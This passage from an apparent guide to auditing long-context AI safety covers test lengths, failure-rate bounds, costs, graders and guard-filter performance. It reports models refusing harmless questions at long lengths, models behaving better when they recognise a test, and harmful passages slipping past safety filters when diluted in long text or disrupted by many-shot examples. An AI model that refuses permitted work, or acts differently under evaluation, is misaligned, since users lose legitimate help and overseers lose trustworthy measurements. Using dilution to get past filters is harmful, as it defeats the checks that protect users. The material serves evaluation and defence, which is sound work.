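| F | 400,000 | Same as C | Last page | C | Position |
| G | 400,000 | Same as C, uploaded in ten parts with ordinary questions in between | Halfway | C | One document or many turns |

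Each version differs from its comparison in one planned way, although B and C also dilute the passage and move it further from the question. The auditor can use E and F to check whether position could explain a difference between A and C. For the conflicting clauses, the auditor would instead vary the distance between the two annexes. The open requests have no passage to move, so they need only versions A to D and G.

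If users can also type the question before uploading the file, the auditor needs a second set with the question first and should report its results separately. At $5 per million input tokens, reading versions A to F once costs about $9 per case. Version G alone costs about $11 because the reviewer re-reads the growing file at each of the ten turns. The number of cases needed and the lengths to add between 9,000 and 400,000 depend on how small a failure rate the certificate has to rule out.

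### When a model can tell it is being tested

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would in real use, and the certificate will overstate its safety. Some giveaways are easy to fix. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified inputs as tests mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions. In Lim and Neo's experiments, Kimi K3 described an invented file identifier as looking like a "fake mocked value". A contract in which every party is called "Company A" would also give the test away, as would a harmful request unrelated to the preceding 40 turns, or the absence of the product's usual instructions and tools.

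Auditors have two ways to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls unprompted and prompted evaluation awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often the model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell test records from real ones when asked. The unprompted measure gives a lower bound because a model may notice the test without mentioning it. The prompted measure is probably closer to an upper bound.

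In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed the tested model one audit transcript and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. With ordinary model-written audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. Having the auditor model draft several versions of each message and revise them with feedback from the tested model raised these figures to 26%, 7% and 6%. Running coding tests inside software that imitates the real product also helped, but the newest models still recognised nearly all the audits.

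Continuing real sessions worked better than building scenarios from scratch. In comparisons with other real sessions, Lim and Neo's continuations won 42% of the time, the real sessions they extended won 43%, and scenarios built from scratch won 29%. The comparison used ten sessions, and each continuation lasted at most three exchanges, so it doesn't show whether longer continuations would stay realistic.

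There is some evidence that longer test inputs may not seem more realistic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor model more turns, the transcripts they selected for worst behaviour or greatest realism were three to five times as long as ordinary ones. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the most realistic of these scored about the same as ordinary audits, and Ahlqvist and colleagues think the extra length could be one reason. In a paired test, if the model recognises the long version as a test more often than the short one, it may behave better in the long version, which would hide a real effect of length. Auditors should therefore measure how often the model takes an input for a test at each length, and compare this with the rate for real inputs of the same length.

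Making a test more realistic also changes what it measures. In the more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm hidden in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored better, partly because the rewritten scenarios no longer contained the situations that had led it to take drastic action. Many of the scenarios had drifted from their original purpose during revision, so the auditor has to check that each one still tests what it was written to test.

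Models will inevitably recognize some tests, because many of the most serious requests would look like a test in any setting. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In one group of tests by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed suspicion of an alignment test in only 1.2% of runs, but a separate copy of the model, when asked, identified every run as a test.

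## Choosing how many lengths and how many trials to run

The contract reviewer's test set has three widely spaced lengths: 9,000, 190,000 and 400,000 tokens. The auditor has to decide how many lengths to add and how many requests to run at each. Testing more lengths makes the auditor more likely to notice a range where the system fails, and running more requests at each length makes a clean result stronger evidence, but both raise the cost.

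### Spacing the lengths

An auditor should space the lengths by a constant factor, usually two or four. Ten evenly spaced lengths up to a million tokens would start at 100,000, where Grok 4 Fast's scores had already collapsed. Six lengths that quadruple (1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and about a million) cover the same range and put four of the six below 100,000. Doubling from 1,000 to about a million takes 11 lengths.

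Known effects of length also tend to depend on the ratio between lengths, as in the power law for many-shot manipulation. If each length is four times the previous one, the longest uses about three quarters of all the tokens, so leaving out the shorter ones saves little.

The auditor has to test the longest reachable input, even if it doesn't fit the pattern. The two many-shot forecasts conflicted, and GPT-4.1-nano refused less often beyond 200,000 tokens, so extrapolating from shorter lengths can't replace that test.

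Where neighbouring lengths give different results, the auditor adds a length between them, equal to the square root of their product. Hadeliya and colleagues found that Grok's task scores dropped abruptly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, while its refusal rate declined gradually from about 5,000. To locate the drop in task scores, the auditor would first add a length of about 71,000 tokens. If the result there looks like the one at 50,000, the auditor tries 84,000, and if that does too, 92,000. Three added lengths narrow the gap from a factor of two to about 9%. The auditor can skip this search if the operator is willing to limit inputs to 50,000 tokens.

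The auditor also needs a rule for when two results differ enough to justify testing another length. In the previous section's paired example, 15 of 100 requests got a different result at the longer length, and 12 of those got worse. If length had no effect, 12 or more of the 15 would get worse only 1.8% of the time. Even a difference that chance would produce one time in five justifies testing another length, because a missed change leaves a failure inside the certified range, while a false alarm only adds runs.

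This procedure can miss a narrow peak in the failure rate between two tested lengths that both look fine, so the auditor can also run some requests at random lengths. Suppose a system fails 20% of the time in a band that covers a tenth of the range between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and never outside it. Tests at the two ends would find no failures. With 300 requests at lengths drawn uniformly from the range, the average failure rate is 2%, and the auditor has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure. If none fail, the auditor can bound the average failure rate over the whole range, but not the rate at any particular length.

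### What zero failures show

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials.

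| Requests per condition | No failures: bound for one condition | One failure: bound for one condition | No failures in any of 72 conditions: joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The formula assumes that the requests are a random sample of those the certificate covers. If somebody picked the requests by hand, the bound applies only to requests like those on the list. The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, but AgentHarm's 176 samples, for example, come from only 44 tasks. If a system passed all of them, the bound would be 1.7% with 176 independent cases and 6.6% with 44, and the correct bound is probably closer to 6.6%.

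Sending one request 300 times gives different information from sending 300 requests once each. Suppose 1% of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. Sending 300 different requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer, but sending 30 requests ten times each has only a 26% chance. If every request instead gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, both designs have the same 95% chance. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on new requests, and use repeats to measure what an attacker gains by trying again.

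### Many conditions at once

A condition is one combination of length, placement and kind of content. If all 72 conditions in an audit have a true failure rate of 1%, on average three or four of them will show no failures in 300 trials, and an auditor who reported those as safer than the others would be wrong. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of conditions. For 72 conditions this gives 0.07% each, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure from 1% to 2.4%. If no condition shows a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that all 72 failure rates are below 2.4%. A joint bound of 1% would take 724 trials per condition instead of 300.

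The uncorrected 1% is valid only if the auditor commits in advance to withhold certification unless all 72 conditions are clean, with no retakes. A system with a failure rate of 1% or above in any condition would then pass at most 5% of the time, because that condition must produce no failures in its own 300 trials. An auditor who reports conditions separately, or lets the developer fix a problem and try again, should use 2.4%.

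The auditor should report each length separately, because pooling all the runs makes the result look much stronger than it is. No failures in 21,600 runs bounds the average failure rate at about 0.014%, but only for the mix of conditions the auditor chose. Suppose a system fails 6% of the time at 128,000 tokens and never at the five other lengths, with 3,600 runs at each length. It fails 216 times, which is 1% of all runs. Certifying it as "99% safe" would be accurate but would mislead a law firm whose files are usually about 128,000 tokens long.

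### What the full test costs

For a system that accepts up to 200,000 tokens, an auditor might test six lengths (1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 200,000), three positions for the request (before, in the middle of, or after the surrounding text), and four kinds of text. That makes 72 conditions, and 300 requests in each make 21,600 runs. The six lengths add up to 413,000 tokens and each length gets 3,600 runs, so the model reads about 1.49 billion tokens, which costs about $5,900 at $4 per million.

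Adding a length of about one million tokens costs another $14,400, more than twice as much as the other six lengths combined. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, 500-token answers add only about $220 to the 21,600 runs, but 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per run add about $2,200.

The next table uses prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, both from November 2026, and from a price list OpenAI published in September.

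| Model | Input price per million tokens | Six lengths up to 200,000 tokens | Adding the longest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 at any length | $5,900 | $14,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 at any length | $11,900 | $28,800 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December 2026 | $4, with no separate long-input price | $5,900 | $14,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $2, or $4 above 200,000 tokens | $3,000 | $14,400 |
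| GPT-6 Astra | $10, or $20 above 272,000 tokens | $14,900 | $66,400 (at 922,000 tokens) |

Surcharges apply to the whole request, so slightly exceeding the length threshold can be expensive. Adding 500 tokens of instructions to a 200,000-token document doubles the price of every Gemini 3.1 Pro run at that length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

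Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer batch processing, which returns answers later at half the price. This is the simplest way to save money on tests that consist of a single input and answer, because it doesn't affect the statistics. It suits agents poorly, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

Caching saves more but affects what the test can show. The service stores text that the model has already read and charges less to reuse it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time a request reuses it. A condition with 300 requests of a million tokens each costs $1,200 at full price. With caching, it costs about $108 if the auditor uses ten documents with 30 requests each.

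However, ten documents are a small sample. If the document determines whether the system fails, a clean result shows only that fewer than about 26% of such documents cause failures. Caching also works only for text that is identical from the start of the input, so it saves nothing when the request comes before the document. Some services also charge for storage, such as Google, which charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour for its third-generation Pro model.

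### Cutting the cost

Software testers often use covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every pair of settings at least once but not every combination. The full test has 72 combinations, but 24 are enough to cover every pair. The auditor runs each of the six lengths with each of the four kinds of text, and rotates the three placements so that every length and every kind of text appears with all three. This costs about $2,000, compared with $5,900 for the full test.

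The saving grows as the auditor adds factors. Adding GPT-6 Astra's five reasoning settings raises the number of combinations to 360, but 30 conditions still cover every pair. At $4 per million tokens, running those 30 instead of all 360 cuts the cost from about $29,700 to $2,500.

A covering array will include the settings that trigger any failure that depends on one setting or on two together. If a failure needs a particular combination of length, placement and kind of text, the 24 conditions have only a one-in-three chance of including it. When a condition fails, the auditor can't tell which setting is responsible and has to rerun it with one setting changed at a time.

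Staged testing saves more by spending little on most conditions and a lot on a few.

1. **Screen.** Run 30 requests in each condition of a covering array, starting with the shortest lengths. A condition that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance of showing at least one failure, but a condition that fails 1% of the time has only a 26% chance.
2. **Follow up.** Where failures appear, add lengths in between and change one setting at a time to find the worst combination.
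3. **Confirm.** At each length, run 300 new requests with the worst combination found.

The last stage uses new requests because the auditor chose its combinations for their results in the screen, where some will have looked bad by chance. If the screen finds no failures, the auditor has to choose the worst combination from other evidence, such as log-probabilities or earlier findings that text on the subject of the request is harder for most models.

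The table compares the three designs for seven lengths up to a million tokens, assuming no failures.

| Design | Runs | Input tokens | Cost at $4 per million | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 25,200 | 5.1 billion | $20,300 | All 84 conditions below 2.4% |
| Every pair | 8,400 | 1.7 billion | $6,800 | 28 conditions below 2.1%; 56 not tested |
| Staged | 2,940, plus follow-up | 0.6 billion | $2,400, plus follow-up | Seven conditions below 1.6%; 21 below about 10% each; 56 not tested |

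For most audits, the staged design is the best use of the money, because the auditor can spend part of the $17,900 saved on more requests or longer sessions. The full grid makes sense when a failure would be severe and the auditor has no idea which settings make it likely.

If the standard is no failures in 300 trials, the auditor can also stop at the first failure, which a system that fails 5% of the time will produce after 20 runs on average. The auditor can reject such a system cheaply by starting with short inputs, since 300 requests at 4,000 tokens cost less than $5, while one request at a million tokens costs $4.

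Stopping early because the results look good doesn't work the same way, because the bound then rests on fewer trials. The certificate should also list every attempt, because retakes make a system more likely to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 300-trial test about 5% of the time, but if the developer can submit the same system up to five times, it passes at least once about 22% of the time.

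### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A bound of 1% is weak for a service that handles a million requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate rarer failures from a small test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). They measure each request's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to that request shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of 0.1% will almost always look safe if an auditor tries it only once.

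The method estimates how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the value that only one in n of the probabilities reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, just as the many-shot curve falls with the number of shots. They fit the curve to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger n.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 0.012% probability of failure (9 nats), and the riskiest single request has a 0.25% probability (6 nats). The figure in nats therefore falls by a third with each tenfold increase in requests. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 requests is 4 nats, or 1.8%, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is 2.7 nats, or about 7%. Trying each of the 1,000 requests once would most likely have shown no failures.

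Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution were too low 72% of the time. An auditor could use such a forecast to decide whether a system needs more testing, but a tenfold margin of error is too wide for a number in a certificate.

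The forecast also holds only if later requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who adapts to the system breaks that assumption, and so does a change in input length. Jones and colleagues did not vary input length, so an auditor would need a separate forecast for each length.

Measuring rare failures by repeated sampling can be expensive. To measure a probability of 0.25%, the auditor needs about 1,000 answers to each request. For 1,000 requests at 64,000 tokens, the input costs about $13,000 even with Opus 5.5's caching discount. Using log-probabilities costs $256, because the model reads each input only once. Jones and colleagues relied mostly on log-probabilities, but these cover only one particular wording or keyword.

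*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses per-request estimates to forecast the chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed a chosen level of risk. If F is the share of tested requests at or below that level, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if F is 99.9%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed the level.

The forecasts matched the results well when the researchers used 30% of 7,725 requests to predict the other 70%. But the forecast covered only about 2.3 times as many requests as it was based on, compared with up to 900 times for Jones and colleagues. The requests consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so if paraphrases of the same original were on both sides of the split, the test was easier than predicting new requests.

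### Whether a formula can predict where behaviour changes

All these methods need measurements at the length in question. Two physicists at George Washington University have proposed a formula for when a model's output turns from good to bad. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived it for a single attention head, one of the many parts of a model that weigh earlier text when choosing the next token. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, gave an approximate version for complete models:

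n* = Σ (P·B − P·D)·e^(P·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B)·e^(B·B/T)]

- **n\*** is the number of good statements the model makes before its first bad one, rounded up. If the result is negative, the model's first statement is bad.
- **P** is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents one item in the conversation so far. The sum runs over all such items.
- **B** and **D** are vectors for good and bad content. For a question about the shape of the Earth, these could be "round" and "flat".
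- **T** is a fixed scaling constant. The dot between two vectors means their dot product, which is larger when they point in similar directions.

The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours good content over bad, and the denominator measures how much each good statement moves the model towards a bad one. If good content aligns more closely with itself than with bad content, the denominator is negative and the output can stay good indefinitely. Adding text that aligns with bad content lowers n*, which is consistent with the evidence that what fills the context matters.

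Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models in 18 combinations of model and prompt. It correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later in 16 of them, three more than if it had always guessed "immediately". The models have 124 million to 410 million parameters, and the best known, GPT-2, dates from 2019 and has no refusal training. For larger models, Johnson and Huo cite another group's tests of GPT-4o, in which 53% of 1,200 responses contained harmful content. They argue that the pattern of results fits their formula, but they couldn't calculate predictions for GPT-4o because they had no access to its internal vectors.

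*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) derives a related condition in a simplified attention-only model and reports that tipping comes later as the number of layers increases. A tipping point measured in a small model may therefore be wrong for a larger one, even if the mechanism is the same.

Neither formula gives the input length at which a system starts to refuse less. They count the statements a model has generated, not the tokens it has read, and none of the tests measured refusals as the input grew. A developer could try to adapt the formulas because it can read its own model's vectors, but an outside auditor with only API access can't calculate n*.

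## Scoring the answers and testing the safety filters

A refusal is usually easy to score in a short prompt, since a model that declines a request for help with fraud has almost certainly done so because of the fraud. At 400,000 tokens, the model may have declined because it lost track of the file, and scorers who can only mark answers "safe" or "unsafe" will mark that failure "safe".

### Refusals that length causes

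The best evidence comes from questions with nothing harmful in them. *Prompt Design at Scale*, a July 2026 study, used a program to generate an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Five models read extracts of increasing length and answered questions about them. Some questions asked for a fact in the text, some asked for a fact missing from it, and others contained a false premise. For example, one question gave the width of a star as 500 thousand kilometres, when the text said 412 thousand, and asked whether that was right. A good answer corrects the figure. The table shows how often the models declined to answer the false-premise questions.

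| Model | 2K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

The models rarely agreed with the false figure, doing so 8.3% of the time in the worst condition. They never invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts, although a model that declined every question would also score perfectly on that part of the test.

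Haiku and Sonnet 5 could usually look up a fact at lengths where they declined most requests to check one. Asked directly for a fact, Haiku still answered correctly about 73% of the time at 128K, and Sonnet 5 about 75% of the time at 512K. Some of the wrong answers to direct questions were also refusals. When the text was in Markdown (a simple formatting style) at 512K, three quarters of Sonnet 5's failures were statements that it had insufficient information. Training that penalises confident mistakes may have taught the models to abstain when unsure, but the study did not test this.

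The paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and each percentage rests on only 20 different questions, repeated in four formats. The rise in refusals also appeared in a check that used the same 20 questions at every length. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) describes something similar in open models that search for information over many steps, where long contexts led the models to give uncertain answers too early.

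Fu and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 100% safe on explicitly stated harmful requests at 64,000 tokens. At roughly that length, the same model declined 70% of harmless questions about star systems. The two tests used different text and questions, so an auditor cannot tell how much of the 100% reflects judgement about harm rather than a general tendency to refuse. A matching set of harmless requests would have shown this.

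### Benign controls

The most informative benign control is a harmless twin of a harmful request. The twin has the same file, length, placement and nearly all the same wording, and differs only in the detail that makes the original harmful. If the contract reviewer asks for help backdating a signature page in the harmful case, the reviewer asks for help putting today's date on it in the twin. Where the harmful case has a planted passage, the twin has an ordinary clause of the same size in the same place.

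An auditor can't use twins alone to tell a model that has become more cautious from one that has stopped working, because both decline them. The auditor therefore adds lookups, which are non-sensitive questions with a one-line answer somewhere in the file. The figures below are invented and assume 100 requests of each kind. The first row shows how all four systems behave at 9,000 tokens, and the other rows show them at 400,000.

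| System and length | Harmful requests declined | Harmless twins declined | Harmless twins completed correctly | Lookups correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, 9,000 tokens | 92 | 3 | 95 | 98 | |
| A, 400,000 tokens | 92 | 5 | 92 | 96 | Behaviour has held up |
| B, 400,000 tokens | 98 | 45 | 52 | 95 | Caution |
| C, 400,000 tokens | 90 | 7 | 48 | 70 | Confusion |
| D, 400,000 tokens | 95 | 83 | 12 | 30 | Loss of ability |

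B and D have the best refusal rates. B can still read the file, but it now declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. C rarely declines these harmless twins but gets 45 of them wrong, for instance by editing the wrong annex. D fails at nearly everything, including lookups.

If D's breakdown is equally likely to hit harmful and harmless requests, the auditor can estimate how it would judge requests that it actually processes. Let r be the share of harmful requests declined and d the share of harmless twins declined. The share of harmful requests that the model declines when it hasn't broken down is

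j = (r − d) ÷ (1 − d)

For D this is (0.95 − 0.83) ÷ 0.17, or about 71%, compared with 92% on short inputs. D engaged with about 17 of the 100 harmful requests and helped with five. Somebody who sent the same request ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting help at least once if the tries were independent. The formula doesn't suit B, whose extra refusals depend on the subject of the request.

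The same controls are useful for agents. In Zhou and colleagues' office tasks, the computer-use agent UI-TARS-1.5 completed only 60.0% of the harmless versions, so its rate of harmful actions partly reflects tasks it couldn't do in either version.

The controls also have to use the same format as users' documents. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Haiku answered 82% to 87% of lookups correctly at 128K when the encyclopedia was in Markdown, prose or tables, but 38% when it was plain text with the markup stripped out. An auditor who converted a firm's contracts to plain text might find failures that customers never encounter, or miss failures that customers do encounter.

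On the scoring sheet, each answer then gets one of five labels:

- the model declines and gives the harm as its reason;
- it declines for another reason, or for none;
- it gives a harmless answer;
- it gives a harmful answer;
- its answer is unreadable or about something else.

Refusals that come after an agent has begun to act belong with the testing of agents. Before the test, the auditor should decide how far scores on the controls, the twins and lookups, may fall before a length counts as unusable. If they fall further than that at 400,000 tokens, a high refusal rate there can't support a certificate, and the operator should set the input limit below that length.

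### Why graders fail on long material

Auditors can't have people read every test input, because one 400,000-token file takes 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most audits therefore use a language model as the grader. A grader that hasn't seen the document may misjudge an answer that quotes it, but one that sees the whole document has the same difficulties with length as the system under test. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) that current frontier models miss dangerous actions more often when they review longer transcripts.

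Lu and colleagues built their grader to avoid both problems by dividing the work among three copies of GPT-4o mini.

1. A risk analyser reads only the instruction and lists what a safe and an unsafe answer to it might do.
2. A context summariser reads the document and the instruction, and condenses the document to its main points and whatever bears on the instruction.
3. A judge reads the list, the summary, the instruction and the answer, and labels the answer safe or unsafe.

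This grader was 92% accurate on 500 hand-checked answers. A single GPT-4o mini scored 86.0% and the larger GPT-4o scored 83.6%, so using a bigger model did not help. The two classifiers built for safety scored 83.8% and 87.0%. Removing the summariser from the three-part grader lowered its accuracy to 89.6%, which is 12 fewer answers graded correctly.

The 92% comes from a benchmark whose documents average 5,424 words, so it doesn't show how well the summariser works on a file 50 times as long. Lu and colleagues also left out the summariser when they graded instructions without documents, so slightly different graders scored the two sides of their comparison. That difference can't explain drops of 40 or 60 points, but it could matter for a model whose score hardly moved.

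In an audit, it is often better to give the judge the harmful passage and the pages around it word for word than to give it a summary. The auditor can do this because they built the input and know where the passage is. This removes the risk that the summariser leaves out the one sentence that matters or follows an instruction planted in the file.

Giving a judge a long list of criteria is also risky. In another experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale*, models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow at once. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Grading is a different task from writing, but a judge with 80 criteria will probably skip some.

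### Validating the grader at each length

Even 92% accuracy is poor for a system that rarely fails. If the grader catches a share S of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share F of safe ones, and the true unsafe rate is p, the measured rate is

m = p·S + (1 − p)·F

If the scorer flags 92% of unsafe answers (S) and wrongly flags 8% of safe ones (F), a system that never gives an unsafe answer has a measured unsafe rate of 8%, and a system with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of 9.7%. The auditor can calculate the true rate p from the measured rate m using p = (m − F) ÷ (S − F), but when p is small, the accuracy of the result depends almost entirely on how precisely the auditor knows F.

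Measured failure rates are more misleading when the grader's errors change with length. Suppose the grader flags 95% of unsafe answers on short inputs but only 60% on long ones, and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers at both lengths. If a system gives unsafe answers 5% of the time on short inputs and 10% on long ones, the measured rates would be 6.7% and 7.8%. The true rate doubles, but the measured rate rises by only about a sixth. Missed failures also raise the upper bound on the failure rate when a test flags no answers. With 300 trials, that bound is normally about 1%, but it is about 1.7% if the grader misses 40% of failures.

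The auditor therefore has to measure S and F separately at each length, against human labels. Two people label each answer without seeing the grader's label or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. The labelers don't need to read the whole file if they have the request, the relevant passage and a way to search the rest.

The main difficulty is finding enough unsafe answers to estimate S, the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches. If a system fails 1% of the time, 100 randomly chosen answers will contain about one unsafe answer, which is too few. If the grader catches 90 of 100 unsafe answers, the auditor can place S between about 83% and 94%. When the audit doesn't produce that many unsafe answers at some length, the auditor can take them from a weaker model, or reuse those from the short version of a pair and have the grader judge them again with the long file attached.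 Reusing answers works because both versions of a pair contain the same request and passage, so the correct label usually doesn't change, but the auditor still has to check that nothing in the added text changes it.

People can label every answer in the confirmation runs, which a staged design relies on most. Seven context lengths with 300 answers each make 2,100 answers, which would take one person 105 hours at three minutes per answer. That may be less work than arguing about the grader's error rate afterwards.

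### How safety filters do on long text

A safety filter can hide a model's weaknesses from the auditor, and it can fail at context lengths where the model doesn't, so the filter needs its own test.

Chen, Wu and Hu tested 15 filters at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words in *LongGuard* (August 2026). The filters use 13 models, two of which appear at both a strict and a loose setting. The researchers took short harmful and harmless texts from 17 public benchmarks and inserted each at one of five positions in neutral Wikipedia passages. The main test set has 30,400 inputs.

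Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful texts that the filters detected fell by an average of 50.12 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts they correctly passed fell by 1.30 points.

| Filter | Harmful text detected, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless text passed, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
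| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

At 256 words, WildGuard looked slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. At 32,768 words, WildGuard detected almost nothing, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the best of all 15 filters. ShieldGemma scored perfectly on harmless text at the longest length because it passed everything, including harmful text. An operator who watches only for complaints about wrongly blocked messages would think the filter improves as inputs get longer.

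The average change on harmless text was small, but some filters changed a lot. Several became more lenient, while WildGuard's score on harmless text dropped by 27 points and that of Nvidia's NemotronGuardV3 by 32. At 32,768 words, these two failed to produce a readable verdict in 39.7% and 36.0% of cases, and Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable verdict as an error. In a real product, the operator's software may block a message or let it through when the verdict is unreadable, and the auditor has to find out which.

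The filters detected harmful text more often at the very start or end of an input than in the middle. For user inputs, this gap grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. Filler on the same subject as the harmful text improved detection by 2 to 4 points, whereas relevant documents made the models in Lu and colleagues' tests less safe. The hardest text for a model is therefore not necessarily the hardest for its filter, and an auditor who tests with only one kind of text may miss a weakness in the model or the filter.

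### Separating dilution from length

Adding text to an input both lengthens it and dilutes the harmful passage in it. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects with a paired design. In one set of inputs, they surrounded the harmful passage with Wikipedia text, so length and dilution grew together. In the other, they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the input, so only the length grew.

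| Input | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage with harmless filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| Harmful passage repeated throughout | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

Length alone produced about a third of the fall, which leaves about two thirds for dilution. The split is approximate, because repeating a passage a hundred times may itself make it easier or harder for a filter to recognise.

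Two further results support dilution as the main cause. The filters caught the harmful passage 73.7% of the time when it made up at least half of a user's input, but 31.7% of the time when it made up less than 0.5%. Chen and colleagues also tested six filters by hiding everything except the harmful passage from the part of the filter that makes the decision, and detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left only an equally short stretch of harmless filler visible, detection fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful part remains.

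The contract reviewer's 2,000-token planted passage is 0.5% of a 400,000-token file. If the reviewer's filter behaves like these, it will miss most passages planted in files for the largest deals, and a test on the passage alone would not reveal this.

The study used artificial inputs of at most about 44,000 tokens and tested only open filter models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The fall persisted when the researchers replaced the Wikipedia text with real conversations, program code or Chinese text, with drops of 33 to 41 points across six filters. The filters in large developers' own products may do better or worse, and an outside auditor can find out only by testing them.

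### Checking text in chunks

If dilution is the main problem, the obvious fix is to split the input into chunks, check each one separately and flag the whole input if any chunk looks harmful. Chen and colleagues tried chunks of 64 to 512 words. Their full method checks the whole input first and splits it only if that check finds nothing. The chunk size depends on the input's length and on whether it is a user's message or a model's reply.

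They scored the result with F1, a 100-point measure that falls both when a filter misses harmful text and when it flags harmless text. Without chunking, average F1 across six filters fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. With chunking, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4. On a separate set of many-shot inputs, chunking raised average detection from 73.6% to 100%. Without it, YuFeng-XGuard had detected only 10.6% of these inputs, mostly because the examples in them disrupted its output and made 88.1% of its verdicts unreadable. So many-shot manipulation can disable a filter as well as a model. That set contained no harmless inputs, though, so the 100% doesn't show how often chunking would block ordinary users who paste in long lists.

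The cost in computing was moderate. The filters processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single check at 256 words, and 2.94 times as many at 32,768. The cost in false alarms was more serious. Across all lengths, the share of harmless inputs that the filters flagged rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. At 32,768 words it was 34.9% with 512-word chunks and 75.5% with 64-word chunks, because every extra chunk is another chance to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag a harmless input of N chunks with probability

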